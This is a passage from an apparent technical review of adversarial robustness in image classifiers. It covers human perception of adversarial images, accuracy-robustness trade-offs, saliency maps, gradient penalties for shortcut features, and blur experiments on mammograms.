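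The four networks' scores average exactly 50%, which suggests that each image compared two networks and every human answer favoured one of the two. If so, the average had to be 50%, and scores near 50% do not mean that the networks have nothing in common with people. But human answers would have favoured a network with humanlike perception in most of its comparisons, and they did not do so for any of the four. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites other evidence that robust networks make different errors from people and may not use humanlike features unless trained to.

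### Guessing what a machine saw

People can sometimes work out which label a network gave to a strange image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most of them, participants had to guess the label a machine had given. Few of the images resembled the faintly perturbed photographs used in the relabelling experiments. Some were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network had confidently labelled as objects. Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, or computer-generated objects with altered surfaces.

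Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table gives both measures.

| Images and task | People who beat guessing | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
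| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, choose your own label from 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, match one of eight images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

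The two columns give very different impressions because, with 48 labels, a person who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that the same method would show 45% of blindfolded participants agreeing with the machine. Average agreement was still well above chance, so people were getting some information from the images.

People seem to have been picking up a broad clue, such as a colour or a curve. One image that a network labelled "volcano" contained a bright orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose between "volcano" and three other things that might contain such a curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten images tested this way, 100 people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who chose between the network's label and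 three random ones, agreed 49.8% of the time. Even with images that at least nine out of ten networks classified alike, agreement fell below chance when the other labels suited the image.

People can easily see and name an orange curve, and it can influence their guess, but few would accept it as good evidence of a volcano. Zhou and Firestone made a related distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express this difference.

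Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda image, even when choosing between two labels. They suggested that this may be due to the limits of human eyesight rather than how people recognise objects, and that some such changes are too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also fail on changes that people see easily, such as a different colour or pose. This is persuasive for colour and pose, where people see the change and ignore it, but eyesight could still explain why people miss much of a two-step perturbation.

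### Adversarial examples as a human phenomenon

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are fundamentally a "human phenomenon", because people choose the notion of similarity that makes a perturbation count as small. Training a classifier only to predict labels does not require it to treat two images as the same just because people do. None of the experiments on human observers challenges this conclusion.

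The usual norms, L-infinity and L2, are poor measures of how similar two images look to people. Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. At the same L2 distance, a perturbation from a robust network can change what most people see, while one from a standard network makes almost no difference.

The phrase could also mean that non-robust features exist for machines but not for people. The results of Veerabadran and colleagues count against a strict version of that claim, because changes of only two steps had some influence on people. People are still influenced far less than networks, and the influence may come from traces of robust features. If it comes from non-robust features, people and networks share some sensitivity to them, but that would not make the features recognisable.

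To recognise a pattern, people would have to accept it as a reason for the label, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. Someone who picks the more catlike of two omelette pictures presumably still thinks both show an omelette, and has not accepted the perturbation as evidence of a cat.

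## What changes when training discourages non-robust features

Adversarial training is the usual way to try to stop a classifier from depending on patterns that people would reject. It trains the model on attacked images, where relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and in the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled the error rate. If non-robust features help predict the label, a model that stops using them should lose some accuracy. But the drop could also come from a weakness in the training method, in which case a better method might avoid it.

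### A limit on accuracy under attack

For some kinds of data, no method can avoid the loss of accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y (1 or −1) with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

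Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who moves every value by 0.06 can change each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time, while the strong feature keeps its sign.

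The theorem covers any attacker with a budget of at least 2η. If a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

The proof works by matching attacked inputs of one class with ordinary inputs of the other:

1. Take the attacked inputs with label 1 whose strong feature is right. Their strong feature is 1, and their weak features now look like those of class −1. They are a share p of the attacked inputs with label 1.
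2. Ordinary inputs with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong look exactly the same. They are a share 1 − p of the ordinary inputs with label −1.
3. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, so it must answer "1" equally often for both. That answer is correct for the attacked inputs and wrong for the ordinary ones.
4. Correct answers under attack can therefore exceed errors on ordinary inputs by a factor of at most p/(1 − p). For attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong, the same argument gives a smaller factor, (1 − p)/p.

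If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can then have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

A classifier can reach the limit of 19% if the average of the weak features is almost always right. Suppose it follows the average, except that when the average and the strong feature disagree, it follows the strong feature one time in five. On ordinary inputs they disagree 5% of the time, so the classifier is wrong on 1%. Under attack the average is always wrong, so the classifier is right only when the strong feature is right and it follows that feature. The strong feature is right on 95% of inputs, and the classifier follows it on a fifth of those, which is 19%.

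More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the limit holds only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong. As p approaches 1, the factor grows without bound and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that standard training produces the fragile classifier here. They analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep a wide margin between the classes, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. When trained on ordinary inputs, it is more than 99% accurate without an attack and less than 1% accurate under one. When trained on attacked inputs, it has accuracy p with or without an attack.

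Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s showed a similar pattern in real images. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly correlated pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

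When there were few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly on MNIST, probably because the attacked images acted as extra examples. As the training set grew, this gain shrank and eventually became a loss.

Although people recognise objects accurately and small perturbations rarely fool them, Tsipras and colleagues argued that human vision may still fit a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They noted that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore.

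Comparisons between models provide further, weaker evidence. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to a formula fitted to the results, fooling a model with 60% accuracy took an L-infinity change of about 0.046, while fooling one with 80% accuracy took only about 0.016. The proposed explanation is that a model must be sensitive to small differences to tell similar dog breeds apart. But the 18 models also differed in design, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them vulnerable.

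### When one classifier can be both accurate and robust

A classifier can sometimes be both accurate and robust even when the data contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues gave an example of data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds a fragile one.

A small change to the earlier two-value example has the same effect. Coordinate one now always equals the label y, instead of nine times in ten, and coordinate two stays at 0.05y. After scaling, both features equal y, so one step of training on the simple loss gives each a weight of 1. The weighted sum times the label is 2 on ordinary images. An attacker who can move each value by 0.1 lowers that sum to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier gets every image wrong. A classifier that uses only coordinate one is always right, even under this attack.

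It is hard to establish whether real photographs resemble this example or the one with 10,000 weak features. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that photographs allow both accuracy and robustness. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found and the attack budget researchers typically use.

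| Dataset | Two training images | A test and a training image | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

If the classes really are this far apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from a new image to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. On CIFAR-10, an attacked photograph of a dog would be at most 0.031 from some dog image and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier would still choose "dog".

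The proof is sound, but the measurements do not establish its premise that every possible image of one class is far from every possible image of another. Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the datasets. Samples from the distribution with 10,000 weak features would easily pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from that distribution. In a set of 50,000 samples, even the closest two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some value, while the attacker needs to change values by only 0.06.

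Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not guarantee perfect performance on the whole distribution. They also noted that the classes in Tsipras's example overlap, because a Gaussian distribution has no outer limit. This is correct, but the overlap would not be visible in a finite sample.

Their experiments are more informative about why current methods lose accuracy. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.8% accuracy on ordinary training images and 83.5% on ordinary test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The network was robust on its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

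They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training and often reduces overfitting. They tried it with adversarial training and with TRADES, a related method that penalises outputs that change quickly near a training image. With one setting of TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% without an attack and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack, so at least part of the loss of accuracy was avoidable. But with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised accuracy only from 83.5% to 85.2% without an attack and slightly lowered it under attack.

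*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and concludes that the amount of training data matters. It mostly studies classifiers whose scores cannot change faster than the input does, which makes it easy to calculate a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under attack. Testing with PGD doesn't give this guarantee because it can miss a stronger attack.

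The features account is compatible with robust training needing more data. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a 2018 model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the data's dimension. They see this as a natural consequence of their thesis, because a model that discards non-robust features has less information to learn from in each image and so should need more images. On this reading, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 could shrink with more data, even if some of it is unavoidable.

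### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a simple case in which they could calculate the effect of adversarial training on each feature. Images from two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same spread. Training estimates μ and the variances. If the values in an image vary independently within each class, the classifier weights each value by its entry in μ divided by its variance, and chooses the class from the sign of the weighted sum.

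In a simple example, each image has two values, with means of 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, and variances of 1 and 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the values are equally useful, and either alone would give 84% accuracy. A standard classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. Using both values, it reaches 92% accuracy, the highest possible for these data. An attacker who can change each image by up to 0.1 in L2 norm reduces this to 76%, mostly by changing the second value.

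The weakness comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's changes are measured in L2 distance, which counts a change of 0.1 the same in either value. But that change is only a tenth of a standard deviation for the first value and a whole standard deviation for the second. The classifier in effect measures changes in standard deviations (Mahalanobis distance), so a change of the same L2 size affects it far more when the attacker makes it to the second value.

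Their first theorem calculates the damage for an attacker who can make changes of any size but pays a penalty for larger ones. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

Σ [C · vᵢ / (C · vᵢ − 1)]² − d,

where vᵢ is the variance of value i, d is the number of values, and C sets the size of the penalty. (The paper states the penalty in terms of the length of the change, but the proof uses the squared length.) With C = 200, the extra loss in the example is 1.01 + 4 − 2 = 3.01, nearly all of it from the second value. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps their total the same, it would be only 0.04. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal.

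The second theorem describes adversarial training against a sufficiently weak L2 attacker. Training still finds the true mean, but replaces each variance v with a larger one:

learned variance = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4).

A smaller λ means a stronger attacker. The attacker in this model moves each image away from the centre of its own cloud, which stretches the cloud, and training fits the larger variances. With λ = 10, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.09 for the first value and from 0.1 to 0.37 for the second. Dividing by the new variances gives weights of 1/1.19 = 0.84 and 0.1/0.137 = 0.73.

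The table compares the two classifiers with a third, whose weights are proportional to the means. The cosine measures how closely the weights align with the line joining the two means. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Classifier | Weights | No attack | L2 attack of 0.1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 10) | 92% | 76% | 0.20 |
| Adversarially trained, λ = 10 | (0.84, 0.73) | 86% | 83% | 0.82 |
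| Weights along the means | (1, 0.1) | 84% | 82% | 1.00 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points without an attack and raises it by 7 under one. It reduces the weight on the second value from ten times the weight on the first to slightly less than the weight on the first, but does not remove it. Setting λ = 10 corresponds to changes with a root-mean-square length of about 0.29 during training, nearly three times the attack budget used to test the classifiers here.

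Random noise can have much the same effect. If training adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to each value, the variances become 1.1 and 0.11, and both weights become 0.91. Accuracy is then 86% without the attack and 83% under it, as with adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to disturb non-robust features more than robust ones. That happens here because the same amount of noise makes little difference to a value that already varies a lot.

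The model is much simpler than a photograph classifier. Its attacker alters an image to look unusual for its class, whereas PGD alters it to look like another class. The model also allows only linear classifiers. But it clearly shows why discouraging fragile features can reduce accuracy even when the second value provides half the evidence, rather than being noise or a fault in the model.

### Cleaner saliency maps

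A saliency map shows which pixels matter most to a model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels to mark where a small change would alter the score most. Tsipras and colleagues found that these maps look like noise for standard networks but follow edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They processed the gradients only by clipping and rescaling them for display.

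They also attacked the networks with much larger budgets than in training. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 4.7, fifteen times the training budget. Images altered to fool a robust network often looked like another class, while those altered to fool a standard network often looked like noisy copies of the original.

The Gaussian example suggests why. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so a saliency map of the standard classifier would mark the second value ten times as strongly as the first. The line joining the means follows the difference between the average images of the two classes, which is closer to what a person would look for. Adversarial training turns the gradient towards that line, raising the cosine of the angle between them from 0.20 to 0.82.

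The third theorem of Ilyas and colleagues generalises this, but only for the worst case. The lowest cosine over all possible means is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest learned variance divided by the smallest. In the example, adversarial training reduces κ from 100 to 8.7, which raises the lowest possible cosine from 0.20 to 0.61. With more than two learned variances, the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient improves for every pair of means.

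Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation that does not depend on Gaussian clouds. Realistic images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. If a model responds less to changes that leave this region than to changes within it, its gradient will lie roughly along the region and so look like a plausible change to a photograph. They confirmed that robust models have this property, whether the robustness came from adversarial training, from adding noise or from penalising large gradients. The stronger the property, the more the models' gradients resembled those of generative models, which learn to produce images.

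They also proved that the most accurate possible classifier has this property. But in the Gaussian example, the most accurate classifier is the standard one, which has the least well-aligned gradient in the table. The two results may be compatible if directions that leave the manifold carry no information about the class. The second Gaussian value doesn't meet that condition, because it varies little but still carries information about the class. If photographs contain many patterns like it, the most accurate classifier might not have clean gradients.

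Srinivas and Bordt distinguish between weak robustness, excessive robustness, and robustness that matches the most accurate classifier. The last row of the table shows how a model could go too far. Its weights align perfectly with the means, but it is less accurate than the adversarially trained classifier both with and without the attack. The model with the cleanest map is therefore not necessarily the most accurate.

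Whether a clean map also tells the truth is a separate matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that help predict the label:

1. Train a model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only a certain share of the pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps the same share from the bottom.
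3. Train a new model on each copy and subtract the accuracy of the second from that of the first.

A positive difference means the ranking puts the more informative pixels first, and a random ranking should give a difference of zero. On four image datasets, the gradients of adversarially trained models passed this test reasonably well. The gradients of standard models passed in some cases, such as a small network trained on SVHN, but failed badly in others.

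In real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels are informative. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where each image has a handwritten digit in either the top or bottom half and a fixed square pattern in the other. Only the digit indicates the class. Gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, while gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves.

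They propose that this happens because the gradient for one image also marks places where informative features appear in other images. If the digit is sometimes at the top, a standard network may be sensitive to the top half even when the digit is at the bottom. They call this feature leakage, which is unrelated to robust feature leakage, and prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset.

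Because of this result, a noisy saliency map is weak evidence that a model uses non-robust features. A standard network's map may look meaningless because the network uses patterns that people can't recognise, as the features account suggests, but it may also look that way because the gradient highlights uninformative parts of the image. In BlockMNIST, the standard network's gradient highlights the square pattern, which contains no information about the class.

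The test also measures something slightly different from faithfulness to the model. A gradient correctly shows how much the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. If it marks the square pattern, the network is sensitive to that part of the image, but it isn't necessarily getting evidence about the class from there. Adversarial training seems to make it safer to assume that it is, by bringing the pixels a network is sensitive to closer to the informative ones.

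Adversarial training produces cleaner saliency maps by changing the model, while other methods clean up the map afterwards. Shah and colleagues cite earlier tests in which several popular methods, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, gave nearly the same map even after the testers had randomised the model or its training labels. Those maps therefore can't have depended much on what the model had learned. A clean map of an adversarially trained network does not have this problem, but it does not explain the decisions of a standard network trained on the same photographs.

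### Measured costs and gains

How much accuracy a model loses depends on the dataset and on the size of the attack it must resist. The 2019 CIFAR-10 model lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, while its accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.5 rose from 0% to 70.9%. The table gives figures from Yang and colleagues for L-infinity attacks, with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet. For TRADES, it shows the setting with the strongest penalty.

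| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, no attack | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than twice as large as in the 2019 experiment, probably in part because this L-infinity budget allows much larger overall changes to each image. These results are from 2019 and 2020, so they do not show the best robust accuracy available now.

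Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs and hardly ever an adversarial one. Based on the 2019 CIFAR-10 figures, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker has altered more than about 6% of the images. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they probably aren't if an attacker can choose which sign the car misreads.

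Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps to attack each image before adjusting the weights, so each update needed about eight gradient calculations per image instead of one.

Training a model to resist small perturbations can make it less resistant to other changes. In one comparison from 2019, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast. Fog alters an image smoothly over large areas, whereas adversarial training mostly improved resistance to finer patterns of change.

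The Gaussian example suggests a reason. Suppose fog removes the difference between the classes in the first value but leaves its variance unchanged. The standard classifier can still use the second value and gets 76% right. The adversarially trained classifier relies mostly on the first value, so its accuracy falls to 53%, barely better than guessing. Non-robust features can therefore help when something other than an attacker corrupts the robust ones.

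Robust training can also help with tasks it was not designed for. In another of the 2019 Distill comments, Reiichiro Nakano tested networks on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given picture. The method adjusts a new image until some of the network's activations match the photograph's content and others match the picture's style. Style transfer had worked well with VGG, an older family of image networks, but failed with standard ResNets. Nakano found that it worked with an adversarially trained ResNet.

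Engstrom and colleagues looked into why VGG works, since its predictions are not much more robust than those of a standard ResNet. They found that the network used to match the style matters far more than the one used to match the content, for which even a standard ResNet was good enough. Style matching normally uses a network's early layers, so they measured the robustness of each layer separately, by comparing

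(largest change in the layer's output after a small change to the image) / (typical difference between its outputs for two images).

A lower ratio means a more robust layer. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that can transfer style, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. Matching the style with only one layer at a time worked for the early, robust layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed for their later ones. In the adversarially trained ResNet, where every layer was robust, even the last layer gave a reasonable result.

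The agreement between layers is better evidence than the comparison of whole networks, because it comes from a single network, where training and design don't vary. But early and late layers differ in other ways, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye. AlexNet and the robust ResNet also left faint checkerboard patterns in the images, so robustness alone does not guarantee a clean picture.

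## Whether models should use only features people recognise

A classifier can be accurate for reasons that no expert would accept. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, called a model right for the right reasons only if its learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Taken strictly, this requires models to use only recognisable features.

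### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues built the demand into training. An annotator marks the parts of each training image that should not affect the answer, and the loss penalises the model for being sensitive to them:

−Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · gₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. In the second sum, Aₙd is 1 if the annotator marked value d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙd is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with that value. The last sum keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

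The method shrinks gradients in irrelevant places instead of enlarging them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

Using log probabilities matters when the model is confident. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and s its log odds. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s, which is only about 1% of the gradient of s when p is 0.99, so a penalty on the gradient of p would be very small for a confident model. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of s. At p = 0.99, its size is still 98% that of the gradient of s.

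To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the shade identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test set but only 55% on the Decoy MNIST test set. When they annotated the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary MNIST level.

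Accuracy on held-out images from the same source is a poor guide to choosing λ₁, because those images contain the same shortcut and a model can score well while still using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about equal in size. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

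Another of their datasets, made of five-by-five-pixel images, has two rules that work equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about a thousand images, 5% of the dataset, made it learn the top-row rule instead. Since the corner rule was also correct, the penalty enforces the annotator's preference even when the rejected pattern is good evidence.

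### Pixels and patterns

The grey squares are easy to mark because they cover known pixels that the digit does not need. In most photographs, the unwanted patterns are harder to separate from the object. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the penalty as preventing the model from focusing on the masked region, and a mask can specify only a region. If an annotator masks the background of a dog photograph, the model can still use any pattern on the dog, including non-robust ones.

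Suppose a and b are two neighbouring pixels on the dog's flank. Let their average be coordinate one of the earlier two-value example, which matches the label nine times in ten, and let half their difference be coordinate two, which is always 0.05y. A person might notice the average as the brightness of the coat but would not notice the difference. A linear classifier scores the image by

w₁ · (a + b)/2 + w₂ · (a − b)/2.

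If the mask covers neither pixel, neither weight is penalised. If it covers both, the squared gradients of the score add up to (w₁² + w₂²)/2, which penalises both weights. If it covers one, the penalty falls on a mixture of the two. No mask penalises w₂ alone. To do that, the annotator would have to penalise the gradient at a minus the gradient at b, which requires already knowing about the pattern.

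Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may be hard to specify when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people. They also offer a method that needs no annotator, which trains a model, marks the places where its gradients are largest, trains another model that avoids those places, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, although some later models relied on the squares again. But the expert must still be able to see how the models differ, so the original difficulty remains if they differ only in patterns that people don't notice.

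Masking every pixel, by contrast, does discourage fragile patterns. In the example, w₂ must be 20 times as large as w₁ for the faint difference to count as much as the average, so the penalty for using the faint difference is 400 times as large. A full mask therefore works like adversarial training. It favours robust features over non-robust ones, without relying on anyone's judgement about what counts as a good reason.

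### Four premises and a hidden assumption

The case for restricting models to recognisable features rests on four premises:

1. A pattern that people do not recognise is not evidence for the label.
2. Such patterns stop working when conditions change.
3. Training can remove a model's reliance on them.
4. The resulting loss of accuracy is worth bearing.

**The premise that unrecognised features are not evidence** is false in the ordinary sense of evidence. A classifier trained on the shifted-label set got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, although everything a person would recognise in its training images pointed to the wrong class. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the last one on the list. If unrecognised patterns carried no information about the label, a model could give them up without losing any accuracy on ordinary images.

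A defender could mean something narrower by "evidence". Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, point out that the features doctors use predict disease for physiological reasons and are not merely correlated with it. That is a good reason to trust those features, but knowing what causes a pattern is different from being able to recognise it.

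Recognition also depends on who is looking. Radiologists can quickly get an overall impression that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is abnormal. According to *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, untrained people cannot pick up this signal. In an earlier study, however, untrained people learned to identify visibly abnormal mammograms better than chance after about 600 practice cases. The abnormalities were presumably evidence before these people learned to recognise them.

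**Many shortcuts fail when conditions change.** Makino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to tell which institution a chest X-ray came from.

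Surgical ink is easy to see, though, and doctors would reject it as evidence because they know why it is there. Features that doctors accept can fail too. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Asthma puts these patients at greater risk, but they had received better care. Doctors recognise asthma as relevant, but the model would still have been dangerous wherever patients with asthma did not receive that care.

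Training can remove a model's reliance on an unwanted pattern when someone can describe that pattern, as the Decoy MNIST result shows. Without a description, the usual method is adversarial training, which reduces reliance on non-robust features but may not eliminate it. Crawford and colleagues found that such features had apparently returned even in a network trained on the robustified set. A small gradient also doesn't establish that the model has stopped relying on a pattern, because it only describes how the model responds to small changes near the training images.

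Whether it is worth losing some accuracy to use only features people recognise depends on the task and on how often conditions change. On Decoy MNIST, the grey squares raised accuracy on the training images from 98% to 99.6% but lowered it on the test images by 41 points, so giving them up is an easy choice. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4.4 points, and someone who expects neither attackers nor new conditions gains little from it.

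The argument also tacitly assumes that robust features are recognisable. Otherwise, training against small perturbations would not produce a model that uses only recognisable features. The grey squares are a counterexample to this assumption. In the task of telling 0s from 9s, their brightness is either 255 or 30. An attacker with a perturbation limit of 0.1, which is typical for MNIST, can change it by about 25 steps, so the shade has a robust usefulness of about 0.77. Adversarial training therefore need not remove it, but no one would accept a grey square as evidence that a digit is a 0.

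Recognisable features can be fragile too. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks on a mammogram, and radiologists treat them as possible signs of cancer. The specks are often hard to see clearly without zooming in, and blurring the image hides them.

### Faithful explanations

Ilyas and colleagues argued that no explanation of a standard model can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. Tidying the explanation afterwards does not solve this, so they wanted training itself to include human preferences about features.

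Ross and colleagues' penalty is one way to do this, since it changes the explanation by changing the model. Ilyas and colleagues suggested viewing adversarial training as another. In their Gaussian example, the attacker's strength sets the balance between preferring robust features and fitting the data. But that preference is only that changes of small L2 length should not matter, which is a very small part of what people want from a classifier.

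The weakest step in their argument is the claim that people cannot understand non-robust features. Under the entanglement hypothesis, many of these features are small parts of recognisable things. If so, an explanation that mentions a dog's nose could be partly faithful even if the model responds to only a few pixels of it. People might also understand a strange pattern once they learn its cause, as Buckner's example of the Doppler effect suggests.

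The MIT group's conclusion is also conditional. It describes what training would have to include if people want robust, interpretable models, and it does not imply that unrecognised features are bad evidence.

### Fine detail in mammograms

The demand that models use only features people recognise is harder to judge for medical scans than for handwritten digits, because an unrecognised pattern in a scan could be an artefact or a sign of disease that nobody has noticed before. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the 2019 claim to such images.

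Makino and colleagues compared radiologists with neural networks by blurring mammograms. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam at one of nine levels of blur, chosen at random, from none to a wavelength of 4 mm on the breast. Five networks, trained from different starting weights, judged every exam at every level.

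Since no radiologist saw an exam twice, the researchers used a statistical model to fill the gaps. It gives the chance that a reader calls a breast malignant as

σ(b + μ + γ + ν),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the particular case, and ν on the reader's habits with that type. The term of interest is γ, the effect of a given level of blur on a given type of lesion. They also measured how well each group of readers separated malignant cases from the rest.

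With microcalcifications, blur made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate, so Makino and colleagues could not conclude that the two use different features. With soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but reduced the networks' confidence and their ability to separate the cases. When the researchers pooled the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks looked about equally sensitive to blur, which hid the difference on soft tissue lesions.

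Seven radiologists then marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions affected the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions had less effect. Much of the fine detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

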